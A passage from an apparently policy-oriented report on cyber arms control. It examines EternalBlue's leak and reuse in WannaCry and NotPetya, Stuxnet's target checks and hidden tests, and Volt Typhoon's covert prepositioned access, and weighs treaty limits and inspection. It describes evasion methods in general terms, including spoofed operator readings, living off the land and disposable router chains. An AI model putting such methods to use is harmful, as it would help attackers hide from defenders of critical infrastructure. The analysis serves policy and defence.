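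Faster discovery could still reduce stocks without a treaty. EUNPDC's *Cyber Disarmament* (2026) describes disarmament for vulnerabilities as disclosing them rather than banning or limiting them. When a vendor finds and patches a flaw, it disarms every government that was keeping it, and nobody has to declare or inspect anything. But even if vendors fixed every flaw that anyone found, attackers could still trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or get in through a supplier.

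## EternalBlue: a capability reused by others once exposed

In May and June 2017, two attacks spread around the world with the help of EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw before either attack began, but it protected only the computers on which somebody had installed it.

### From a secret store to two worldwide attacks

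EternalBlue attacks the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. It lets an attacker run code on another computer without a password and without anyone there opening a file. This makes it well suited to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for five years, according to a case study by Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022).

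In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published samples of hacking tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. It said the tools came from the Equation Group, the name security companies use for the NSA's hackers. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, reportedly after a tip-off. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, along with related exploits, a backdoor named DoublePulsar and a program for managing the tools. The first of the two big attacks came four weeks later. By then, one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017).

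That attack was WannaCry, which began on 12 May. It encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, but paying did not unlock them. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Health officials estimated that the trusts had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, but did not know how much the disruption had cost. The damage could have been worse, but on the first evening a security researcher activated a kill switch in the code that stopped WannaCry from locking computers.

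In December 2017, the US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry (White House, *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack*, 2017). Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, said the attackers had put their tool together from several sources.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program, and used the program to deliver their code. *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, traces that break-in as far back as 14 April, the day the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. NotPetya also demanded a ransom, but the attackers probably had no way to restore the files. The United States attributed the attack to the Russian military. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's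 *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the best estimate of the losses. Eight large companies reported direct losses totaling about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. Their customers lost a conservatively estimated $7.3 billion more because deliveries and supplies stopped. The true total must be higher, since the study leaves out Ukrainian and Russian firms, government agencies and hospitals. One hospital group in Pennsylvania lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

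Nobody has a reliable count of the computers NotPetya infected. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) reported that more than 12,500 computers in Ukraine had encountered it, and that it had infected computers in 64 other countries. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* gives a worldwide total of fewer than 20,000 infections, but Maersk alone reinstalled 45,000 PCs. Microsoft probably saw only the computers that sent it data, and Maersk may have reinstalled some that were never infected.

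### Leak, capture and imitation

The Shadow Brokers leaked part of the NSA's store of exploits, so anyone could download finished code together with the program for running it. A leak is the quickest way for an exploit to spread, but one can also spread when the target of an attack captures the code or when other programmers imitate the technique.

The best evidence for capture comes from *Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the security company Symantec on an espionage group of that name. Symantec names no country, but CBS News describes the group as linked to China. On 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published DoublePulsar, Buckeye used a version of it against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later, the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

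Buckeye's version worked on newer releases of Windows than the one that later leaked, and it had an extra layer of disguise, which the original developers may have added. Buckeye installed it with its own exploit tool, which combined two flaws. EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, two of the NSA exploits that later leaked, used one of these flaws. The other was a zero-day that Microsoft patched only in March 2019.

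Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. It considers it less likely that Buckeye broke into a poorly protected NSA server or got the code from an insider. Buckeye never used the NSA's program for managing the tools, which suggests that it had only a few of them. This fits capture better than a theft of the whole store, but doesn't prove that capture happened. There is also no evidence that Buckeye had EternalBlue itself. Symantec's Eric Chien told CBS News that the company had never seen such a case, so capture may be rare, or defenders may rarely notice it.

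Imitation takes more work because it requires new code, but it can still be fast. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018) describes a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched on 11 November 2014. Somebody published an exploit for it the next day, and attackers were using the exploit two days after that.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell imitation from copying. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) describes attacks through Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024. The hacked websites sent exploits to visitors' phones. Google attributes the attacks, with moderate confidence, to APT29, a hacking group backed by the Russian government.

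The iPhone exploit was nearly identical to one that the spyware company Intellexa had used in September 2023. Both triggered the flaw with the same code and used the same supporting tools, although they behaved differently when an attack failed. Lecigne takes the similarity as a strong sign that both came from the same author or supplier.

The exploits for Android phones look more like adaptation. One used the same flaw in the Chrome browser as an exploit from another spyware company, NSO Group, and triggered it in a similar way, but was otherwise designed differently. This exploit worked on only three versions of Chrome, while NSO's worked on versions 107 to 124. A second exploit resembled one that Intellexa had written for a different flaw three years earlier. If APT29 learned from the older exploit, it reused a method after the original flaw was gone.

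Google doesn't know how the group got the exploits. The group may have bought them, stolen them or recovered them from an attack. It is also unclear how Coruna passed between its three users.

### Why the patch did not end it

Microsoft had patched newer versions of Windows a month before the leak and two months before WannaCry. According to Columbia SIPA, some older versions got a patch only after the leak, and the oldest got none. In England's health service, every infected organization had unpatched or unsupported Windows, but most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. The health service's IT agency had sent urgent alerts in March and April but had no power to make hospitals act on them. None of the 88 trusts it had inspected before the attack had passed.

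Hall and Rowe report that a scan of 80 million internet addresses on 12 July 2017, four months after the patch, still found 50,000 systems vulnerable to EternalBlue. Such scans mostly miss computers behind a firewall, so the real number was probably higher. Other flaws have lasted much longer. Programmers fixed Heartbleed, a flaw in software that websites use to encrypt their traffic, in April 2014, but nearly 200,000 devices were still vulnerable in January 2017.

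Organizations sometimes have good reason to delay an update, because it can interrupt work or break other programs. Some test each update before they install it, and a hospital may hesitate to restart its computers.

EternalBlue lost value against organizations that had installed the patch. Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018) found that NotPetya spread more by impersonating legitimate users than through the flaws Microsoft had patched in March 2017. Microsoft thought this was probably because WannaCry had frightened organizations into patching. CISA also found that stolen passwords were the more effective method in most cases. NotPetya took the passwords from an infected computer with a modified version of Mimikatz, a tool hackers already had, and then used Windows' own administration programs to log in to other machines.

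But the two methods worked together. As Crosignani and colleagues explain, NotPetya could enter an unpatched computer with EternalBlue, collect passwords there and use them to get into patched ones. A large company therefore had to patch almost every computer. A company with 45,000 PCs, like Maersk, that had patched all but one in 10,000 would still have had four or five that the exploit could enter.

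So the same file did severe damage to some networks and almost none to others. Bossert told the White House briefing that WannaCry's damage depended on the quality of people's defences, not the attacker's intentions. Russia and China suffered badly, while most American targets were better protected. As with Coruna, an inspector could not have learned from the code where the damage would be worst.

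### Would earlier disclosure have helped?

Microsoft's Brad Smith blamed governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities and, in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, called on them to report flaws to vendors instead. Bossert replied that the NSA bore no blame, because North Korea had turned the vulnerability into a weapon and used it recklessly. He did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether the government had chosen to keep this flaw.

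Smith's argument is stronger, though earlier disclosure would not have protected everyone. Some people would have ignored a patch in 2012 too, but users would have had five years to install it instead of two months. Windows XP was also still receiving regular updates in 2012.

The Buckeye case strengthens his argument. Buckeye was exploiting one of the flaws behind the NSA's tools almost a year before Microsoft patched it, so disclosing the flaw sooner could have closed a hole that an adversary was using. Rob Joyce had defended secrecy on the grounds that the government was unlikely to close the same holes its adversaries were using. The NSA may not have known that Buckeye was using the flaw, but that would have been a poor reason to keep it secret.

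### What reuse does to a limit

When a country fired a missile under New START, the missile no longer counted. An exploit remains in the attacker's stock after use, and the target may now have it as well. Suppose each attack has an independent chance *q* of giving the target usable code. After *n* attacks, the chance that at least one target has it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 2 percent, this comes to 64 percent after 50 attacks. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows the real value of *q*, and it must vary widely with the tool and the target. But a state that uses an exploit often should expect others to obtain it eventually.

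This creates a problem for the ceiling of 200 exploits discussed earlier. Suppose a state holds exactly 200 when a rival attacks it with a chain of three. If its analysts recover the chain, it holds 203, and the attack has put it in breach of the treaty. It can't simply delete the code, since it needs samples to investigate the attack and detect the next one. Negotiators could exempt captured exploits, but a government could then claim that any extra exploit was captured, and an inspector would struggle to disprove it. They could instead require states to report captured flaws to the vendor within, say, 30 days. This would be a better rule because the vendor's patch would reduce the attacker's stock too, but a state that hoped to use the exploit itself would be tempted to keep quiet about the attack.

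Destroying the exploit would have achieved even less. If American officials had deleted every copy of EternalBlue they held in front of inspectors on 15 April 2017, the US total would have fallen by one, but WannaCry and NotPetya could have gone ahead unchanged because the code was already public. An exploit can be copied and shared without limit, as can the file that holds a trained AI model. Smith's comparison of the leak to the theft of some Tomahawk missiles therefore understates the problem, because a thief who steals ten missiles can fire only ten.

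Reuse also makes it harder to establish who broke an agreement. If the United States had deposited a hash of EternalBlue with other governments, a victim of WannaCry who recovered the exploit might have found a match and blamed the United States. American investigators instead traced WannaCry through the attackers' infrastructure, their habits and how they had combined the borrowed parts. This took seven months and relied on secret intelligence, some of which Bossert said he could not share, so a government that distrusted the United States would have had to accept part of the case without seeing the evidence.

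### Tools that are harder to reuse

EternalBlue was unusually easy to reuse because it worked on ordinary, widely used Windows computers. Hall and Rowe argue that designers of military cyber weapons often tailor them to one system and don't usually intend them for reuse. A payload written for particular machinery, as Stuxnet's was for Iranian centrifuges, is of little direct use to someone whose enemy owns different machinery. Hall and Rowe add that criminals can count on targets forgetting to install updates, but armed forces can't, because they need reliable weapons. WannaCry's method would therefore probably appeal less to a military planner with one well-defended target. But the exploits that deliver a tailored payload may work on any computer with the same flaw, so others could still reuse them.

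An attacker can also encrypt a tool's code with a new key for each target, keep it only in memory or remove it after use. This leaves the victim less to find, so the attacker can keep using the tool for longer and other people are less likely to get it. But the computer has to decrypt the code to run it, and security software may catch it at that moment. Hiding code on the target's disk also doesn't protect it from someone who records the network traffic, which is how Symantec thinks Buckeye may have got its tools.

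Hall and Rowe acknowledge that a well-hidden attack may have little effect on an adversary. Governments and security companies closely examine destructive attacks afterwards, so the attacks most important for a treaty to prevent are also the most likely to expose their code.

Even a captured tool takes skill to use. Buckeye had to supply its own zero-day to make its exploit tool work, and the first version could attack only 32-bit computers until a 64-bit version appeared about six months later. Few criminals could have done this, but the Shadow Brokers' leak gave them code that already worked.

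## Stuxnet: effects that depend on the target and tests nobody sees

EternalBlue could get into almost any unpatched Windows computer of its day. Stuxnet, a worm that a Belarusian antivirus company discovered in June 2010, also spread through Windows computers. But its developers built the destructive part for a single uranium enrichment plant, at Natanz in Iran. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) names the United States and Israel as Stuxnet's main developers.

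### How the worm recognized the plant

The Natanz plant enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, whose rotors turned about a thousand times a second. Pipes connected the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. Small industrial computers called controllers ran the motors and valves. Engineers programmed the controllers from ordinary Windows PCs, which gave Stuxnet a way to reach them.

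Symantec's researchers took the code apart and found that Stuxnet made a series of checks before it interfered with any equipment. On each PC, it looked for the Siemens software that programs controllers. When it reached a controller, it checked the model and the connected equipment, which had to include at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of a motor) from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. It monitored the motors for about two weeks to confirm that they were running in the expected range of speeds. Then it sped them up for 15 minutes. The plant ran normally for about four weeks after that, until Stuxnet slowed the motors almost to a stop over 50 minutes.

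On an office PC, the worm copied itself and tried to send information back to its authors, but it had no machinery to attack. It would not have damaged a factory with only 32 of the right converters either.

An earlier version attacked a different part of the plant. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues trace it to November 2007 or earlier and report that it closed valves. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that closing them trapped gas in the centrifuges, which raised the pressure and strained the rotors. Meanwhile, the code showed the operators a 21-second recording of normal readings on a loop.

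### How much damage it did

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran. The true number was probably higher, because Symantec saw only computers that could contact the worm's control servers, and Iran seems to have blocked that traffic in August.

No outsider counted the broken centrifuges directly. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) worked from the quarterly reports of international nuclear inspectors. They concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Institute for Science and International Security).

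Iran's centrifuges often broke in normal operation. Officials close to the inspectors put normal breakage at up to 10 percent a year, or about 870 centrifuges at a plant of that size. The loss attributed to Stuxnet is therefore roughly a year's breakage at that rate, but it happened within a few months. Albright and colleagues considered whether bad manufacturing was to blame, but thought it did not explain why the centrifuges had taken so long to fail. Iran's president also admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges.

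The Hindu's *Israeli desert complex crucial to undermining Iran's nuclear ascent* (2011), a syndicated New York Times report, says the worm wiped out roughly a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. That fraction may be the same thousand centrifuges divided by a smaller total, since many of the installed centrifuges were not running. Langner calls the outcome unclear because nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the worm infected.

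Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme vary even more. The security company Kaspersky suggested it might be five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* Langner estimated two years, and an article published by Harvard's Belfer Center says probably only a year or so. Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) found the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and argued that the attack may even have benefited Iran, because it made the Iranians more careful about security while the rest of the world relaxed.

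The production figures support the lower estimates of the delay. The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Output rose even in the months when the thousand centrifuges were failing. Barzashka concedes that it might have risen faster without the worm, but a five-year delay is very hard to reconcile with these numbers. Most likely, Stuxnet broke many centrifuges but delayed Iran fairly little.

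### Why code has no yield

The yield of a nuclear weapon is the energy it releases, usually given in thousands of tons of TNT. The damage depends on where the weapon explodes, but an engineer who has the design can estimate the yield without knowing anything about the target.

The effect of code doesn't separate from the target in this way. It can be written as

*E* = *f*(*c*, *k*, *r*, *t*)

where *c* is the code, *k* the configuration of the target, *r* the defender's response and *t* the time of the attack. Roguski adds the attacker's skill and intentions. With Stuxnet, it is possible to keep *c* fixed and see how much the other three matter.

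Stuxnet's effect depended on configuration even among plants that passed all the checks. It set the Finnish converters to speed up the centrifuges steadily for 15 minutes, which Albright and colleagues calculate would add about 317 hertz, or turns per second. Iran's centrifuges were designed to run at about 1,064 hertz, so they would have reached 1,381. But Iran often ran them at 1,007 to reduce breakage, and from there they would have reached only 1,324. The rotors' metal was sure to fail above about 1,400. Vibration might have broken them at a lower speed, but the margin still depended on the operating speed Iran had chosen.

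The effect also seems to have varied within Natanz. Iran had to disconnect 11 of the 18 cascades in one hall, while the hall next to it kept running relatively well. Albright and colleagues suggest that the second hall may have had different controllers or too few of the converters Stuxnet targeted, although Iran may also have replaced broken centrifuges there quickly.

The damage depended on how the defender responded, and the Iranians were used to breakdowns. Their protection system could shut off a failing centrifuge while the rest of the cascade kept running. By Langner's account, Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 as spares. The same code would have done far more damage to a plant with no spares. But Iran may not have been able to keep making spares indefinitely. The institute's update of February 2011, quoted in the Iran Times, estimated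 that Iran had materials for a total of only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. If about 10,000 were already deployed or broken, losing another 1,000 would have used up between a fifth and a half of what remained.

Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each cascade. Langner says this would have made the valve attack useless, without anyone patching anything or knowing about the attack.

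### Machines, money and reach

The number of machines infected would give treaty negotiators a poor substitute for yield, because it doesn't reliably reflect an attack's damage or complexity. Stuxnet infected 100,000 computers and broke perhaps 1,000 centrifuges. NotPetya, which spread indiscriminately, infected fewer computers by Microsoft's partial count but cost companies billions of dollars. The early version of Stuxnet would have infected very few machines because it spread only through infected project files for the Siemens software, yet Langner considers its attack routine about ten times as complex as the later one.

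The number of infections also depends on more than the code. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organizations with a presence in Iran. The version the attackers released in March 2010 accounted for 69 percent of the total. They released an almost identical version in April, partly at the same organization, and it spread much less. Symantec warns that its samples may be unrepresentative, but suggests that the March version may have spread further because it started in a department with laxer security.

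Money lost is closer to what governments care about, but nobody knows the figure for Stuxnet. The price of 1,000 centrifuges would leave out the delay to Iran's nuclear programme, which was what the attackers wanted. The value of that delay could be anything from five years' worth to negative, if Barzashka is right that Iran gained from the attack. A total would also have to include the cost of cleaning infected computers around the world, even though those infections did nothing for the attackers. Like the definitions based on effect, a limit based on losses could be applied only after a weapon had been used.

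A third possibility is to count the systems a weapon could reach. Stuxnet's Windows exploits could reach a huge number until Microsoft released patches in August and September 2010, but for its sabotage code the number may have been one. Depending on which count it used, a treaty would treat Stuxnet as a weapon of mass disruption or as almost harmless. The second count is also easy to change. Langner argues that the attack was highly specific but its techniques are generic, so a programmer could adapt them to other machinery.

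Development effort is also an unreliable guide to how destructive a cyber weapon is, though states presumably put more work into weapons they expect more from. Symantec guessed that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, besides managers and testers, but some of that work went into limiting the damage. Langner found that the valve attack monitored pressure closely and stopped before it destroyed the centrifuges outright, because hundreds of simultaneous failures would have revealed the attack. He calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon" by design, and a cruder program could have caused more destruction with much less code.

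### Could a treaty cap the effect?

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. A similar limit for cyberweapons could apply to the most damage a weapon can do, the damage its owner intends, or the damage it actually causes.

An inspector looking for the worst case would have to work out what the code does to every system it might infect, which requires the target's secrets as well as the attacker's. Albright and colleagues report that international inspectors, who visited Natanz regularly, did not know which frequency converters it used, and that Iran never let them see the control equipment in enough detail to identify the controllers. If the United States had given those inspectors Stuxnet in 2009, they could not have calculated what it would do even at Natanz.

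A cap on intended damage would require agreement about what the code is for. Security researchers had all of Stuxnet to study, with no government trying to stop them, and still disagreed. Albright and colleagues wrote that it had failed if its purpose was to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded if its purpose was to break some of them and stay hidden. Langner initially thought the two attacks ran together, then thought the simple one came first, and discovered years later that the complex one came first.

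Checking a cap on actual damage wouldn't require reading the code, but the victim would have to show what caused the damage. If a treaty had allowed cyber attacks to destroy no more than 500 centrifuges a year, Iran would have had to open its plant to investigators to show how many failures came from the worm and how many from poor manufacturing. A cap of zero is easier to write, because the parties need to agree only that an attack caused some damage. Such a cap doesn't measure weapons, since it is a ban on attacking certain things, like the rule about hospitals discussed earlier.

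Another option is to require checks like those that kept Stuxnet's sabotage code inactive outside its intended target. A state could promise that any destructive program it builds will act only on one identified target. This would limit accidents, and Stuxnet proves that programmers can do it. But an inspector would have to read the code to confirm that the checks were there, and the owner could remove them afterward.

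### What is known about the trials

Langner concluded from the code alone that the attackers must have tested it on a working copy of a cascade, because such a complex program was unlikely to work otherwise. He adds that the copy must have contained real uranium gas, because changes in pressure and speed affect empty centrifuges differently.

Journalists have reported such tests, although their sources are mostly anonymous. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a New York Times article by David Sanger reprinted by the ICRC, describes how officials borrowed centrifuges for what they called "destructive testing". They spread the work over several US national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear workers would not realize what it was for. In the first small trials, the worm made centrifuges change speed so suddenly that they destroyed themselves. According to the Iran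 Times, which also draws on Sanger, the machines came from Libya. Libya had bought them from the same Pakistani network that sold the design to Iran, and gave them up when it abandoned its nuclear programme.

The report in The Hindu places other tests at Dimona, the centre of Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons programme, where experts said Israel had run centrifuges practically identical to Iran's. Neither government would discuss this. The accounts agree reasonably well and fit Langner's reasoning from the code, so tests on real centrifuges very likely took place, though their locations are less certain.

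The Hindu's report also describes an earlier project, in 2008, in which Siemens worked with a US national laboratory in Idaho to look for weaknesses in the company's controllers. Siemens says this was routine work to protect its customers, but it also gave the government laboratory a chance to learn how to attack the controllers used at Natanz. Even an inspector in the room might not have been able to tell which purpose the tests served.

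### Three inspections or seven

Nuclear tests are much harder to hide, because an underground explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments in other countries can record. Even so, governments failed to agree on how to check a complete ban. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, but visiting inspectors could also spy.

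Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the talks did not produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

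Part of the argument concerned cavity decoupling, which means setting off a bomb inside a large underground hole to weaken its seismic signal. The effect is real, but using it would have required suitable rock, a lot of digging and a way to hide the other traces. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban treaty.

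The dispute over three or seven inspections a year was about the small share of seismic signals that remained unclear. Seismographs detected many nuclear tests without anyone's permission, and even when a signal was unclear, inspectors at least knew where to look. A trial of a cyber weapon produces no such signal. The attacker can run it on a private cyber range, like those that testers now also use to measure AI models, and wipe the machines afterwards. The building looks like any other office from outside, and even many more inspections would not help much if inspectors didn't know which building to visit.

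Stuxnet's trials involved real machinery, yet public accounts of them appeared only after the worm had been found. The worm's first version went unrecognized even longer. Somebody submitted a sample to a malware-scanning website in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was until years later.

### What secrecy costs the attacker

A private test is only as reliable as the copy of the target it uses. Stuxnet's developers needed to know the plant's pipes, valves and settings in great detail. Langner thinks the smallest oversight could have left the valve attack with no effect, or crashed the controller and alerted the Iranians.

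Suppose an attack depends on a number of details of the target, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right. If there are 50 such details and the errors are independent, the chance that the copy is right in every respect is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6

With 200 details it falls to about 13 percent. A good design can tolerate some mistakes, so the real odds may be better. But the owner keeps changing the plant, and a test done last year provides little evidence about a valve installed last month.

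The results at Natanz are consistent with this. Small trials had destroyed centrifuges quickly, but most centrifuges in the real plant survived. The institute's February 2011 update concluded that destroying centrifuges by cyber attack may be harder than people think. Some of the difference may have been deliberate, if Langner is right that the attackers wanted to avoid a sudden catastrophe. He also says they may have switched methods in 2009 because the first had achieved nothing.

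Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen reviews, argues more generally that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control, so an attacker who improves one usually loses some of the others. Stuxnet fits this pattern, since it gave the attackers a good deal of control but took years to prepare. Jason Healey objects that the effects seen so far may be small because states have been unwilling to take greater risks. This is a good reason not to treat Stuxnet's modest results as an upper limit on what such weapons can do.

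A nuclear test also shows rivals that the weapon works, which a hidden test can't do. Langner remarks that a country can't show off USB sticks in a military parade, and he speculates that some of the people behind Stuxnet may have seen an advantage in its discovery for this reason. In arms control, hidden tests leave each side guessing how well the other's weapons work and, to some extent, how well its own do.

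This uncertainty could be useful if it made governments reluctant to rely on cyber weapons, so a ban on testing might seem attractive even without good verification. But programmers also use tests to find out whether a weapon will stay within its target. A state that obeyed the ban might end up with weapons that were less reliable and more likely to damage the wrong systems, while defenders would lose the tests they need to protect their own systems.

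### Rare equipment and ordinary equipment

Inspectors have their best chance with attacks on physical machinery, because a realistic test may need equipment that few people own. Langner considers a working enrichment cascade beyond the reach of criminals and terrorists. Export controls already cover some of the parts. The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, include frequency converters that run between 600 and 2,000 hertz, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Purchases also leave traces. Iran acquired Siemens controllers in 2002 or 2003, and international inspectors later established that it had probably diverted them to its nuclear programme. If a country with no enrichment plant began to collect centrifuge parts, intelligence agencies would want to know why.

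Anyone who noticed a state buying centrifuges would probably suspect a bomb programme before a cyber weapon. And the states thought to be behind Stuxnet did not have to buy such equipment. The United States used centrifuges that Libya had surrendered, in laboratories that already did nuclear work, and Israel reportedly used a nuclear site that it had guarded for decades. Watching purchases therefore works better against newcomers than against the countries with the most advanced weapons.

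It also works better for unusual targets than for common ones. Langner points out that modern power plants, substations and chemical plants use standard control systems from a handful of vendors. An attacker can buy these products to practise on, as any engineering firm can, and a utility has to buy the same products to test its defences.

Attackers can also get by with less testing if they don't care which targets they hit. Stuxnet's developers had one plant to attack and needed the code to work there. Someone who attacks 100 ordinary plants with a method that works one time in five can still expect to disrupt 20. Langner expects future attackers to give up reliability for scale. They would not need uranium or centrifuges for testing, and their purchases would look ordinary.

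## Volt Typhoon: access inside another country's networks

To switch off a power station with code, a government first has to get the code into the station's computers. Breaking in takes time, so a government that wants to be able to attack on the first day of a war has to break in during peacetime and keep its access. Security officials call this prepositioned access. The best-known example comes from Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that has entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies.

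### Years of access with very little malware

On 7 February 2024, CISA (2024) issued a warning about the group with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* gives the details, drawing on investigations at organizations the group had broken into. At some of these organizations, the hackers had kept their access for at least five years.

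Volt Typhoon's hackers usually worked in much the same way. They studied the organization and its IT staff, then got in through a flaw in an internet-facing device such as a firewall, often using exploit code that was already public. Next they looked for an administrator's password and used it to log in to the domain controller, the server that checks passwords for a whole Windows network. There they copied the database of accounts. It contains only hashes of the passwords, but an attacker with a copy can try passwords on another computer until the hashes match.

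From then on, the hackers could log in as employees. They did little except look around and sometimes steal fresh passwords. In one case they probably copied the database from three domain controllers over four years. Once inside, they rarely used malware, because the administration tools already on the computers were enough. Security specialists call this living off the land. In some cases the hackers may also have logged in only during working hours, so as not to set off an alert.

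### Silent Train

A connection to an American water company straight from China might attract attention, so Volt Typhoon goes through a chain of other people's devices, such as home routers, and the victim sees only the last one. The group relied on the KV-botnet, a network of hijacked routers, until US agencies disrupted it around the turn of 2024. By then the group had started on a replacement, which researchers at Lumen, an American telecoms company, first saw in regular use in November 2023. Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026) describes this system.

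Zetter (2026) reports in *Silent Train* that the hackers use each chain once, to enter one target, and then discard it. They often stay for only a few hours or minutes and erase their traces before they leave. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, Kapko (2026) quotes Michael Horka, Lumen's lead researcher, as saying that the group could build a new chain in less than two minutes. Sessions lasted about four hours on average.

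An inspector would find very little to count in Silent Train. Horka puts the number of devices in the network at any one moment at "effectively close to zero". Raptor Train, another Chinese network of hijacked devices, had infected more than 200,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

The attackers can keep their access for years while making only these short visits, because a stolen password works until somebody changes it. Between visits, they may have nothing on the victim's network, in which case their access consists only of a password in a file in China.

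Over three years, Lumen notified hundreds of victims, most often in Hawaii, California and Texas. The victims included telecoms companies, defence contractors, universities with military ties, and water, energy and rail operators. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources who say Energy Department facilities were also among them.

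Lumen also helped to uncover four zero-days that the group had used, and probably a fifth. The flaws were in products that let administrators manage many devices, or many customers' networks, from one place. Cisco's own researchers provide some support for these findings. They linked malware that steals keys from one such product to infrastructure that overlaps with Silent Train, according to *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network* (Kovacs, 2026).

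### Spying, sabotage or both

Investigators have direct evidence that the hackers got in, stole passwords and tried to reach the systems that control machinery. CISA reports that they tested manufacturers' default passwords on some control systems. In one confirmed case, they reached a control system from which they could move to a second. Such access could have let them interfere with energy and water controls, but CISA gives no example of their doing so.

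The American agencies infer with "high confidence" that the group's access was preparation for disrupting infrastructure in a crisis or war. They argue that its choice of targets and its behaviour don't fit ordinary espionage, since it took passwords and then did very little. Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in May 2023, but with only medium confidence (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026).

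Horka told Zetter that his team at Lumen had also seen the hackers take documents about military operations and the structure of networks. He thinks the hackers are both spying and preparing for an attack. Lumen's and CISA's accounts may differ partly because they cover different victims. CISA investigated break-ins at infrastructure companies, whereas Lumen also followed break-ins at defence contractors and universities, which have more documents worth stealing.

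*New naval strategy not cyberwar*, a study of Chinese cyber operations against the maritime sector from 2015 to 2025, leans further towards espionage. It describes Volt Typhoon and two other groups as "espionage-forward" and more concerned with secrecy than with open signals. But secrecy is weak evidence of espionage, because a saboteur waiting for a war also has to stay hidden.

The victims' locations are also consistent with both spying and sabotage. Hawaii, California and Texas have major military bases and the communications and supply networks that serve them. China would want to disrupt these in a war over Taiwan, and would want to spy on them in any case. The small utilities among the victims are better evidence of planned sabotage, since it is hard to see which of their secrets would justify years of effort. The intrusions are very probably at least partly preparation for an attack.

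The same foothold can serve both spying and sabotage, which is a problem for arms control. A spy who copies a plan of a power company's network has also collected what a saboteur would need to find the controls. The hackers may not deliver a destructive payload until the day of the attack. Until then, the main evidence of their purpose is their orders, which the victim can't see.

### China's denials and American footholds

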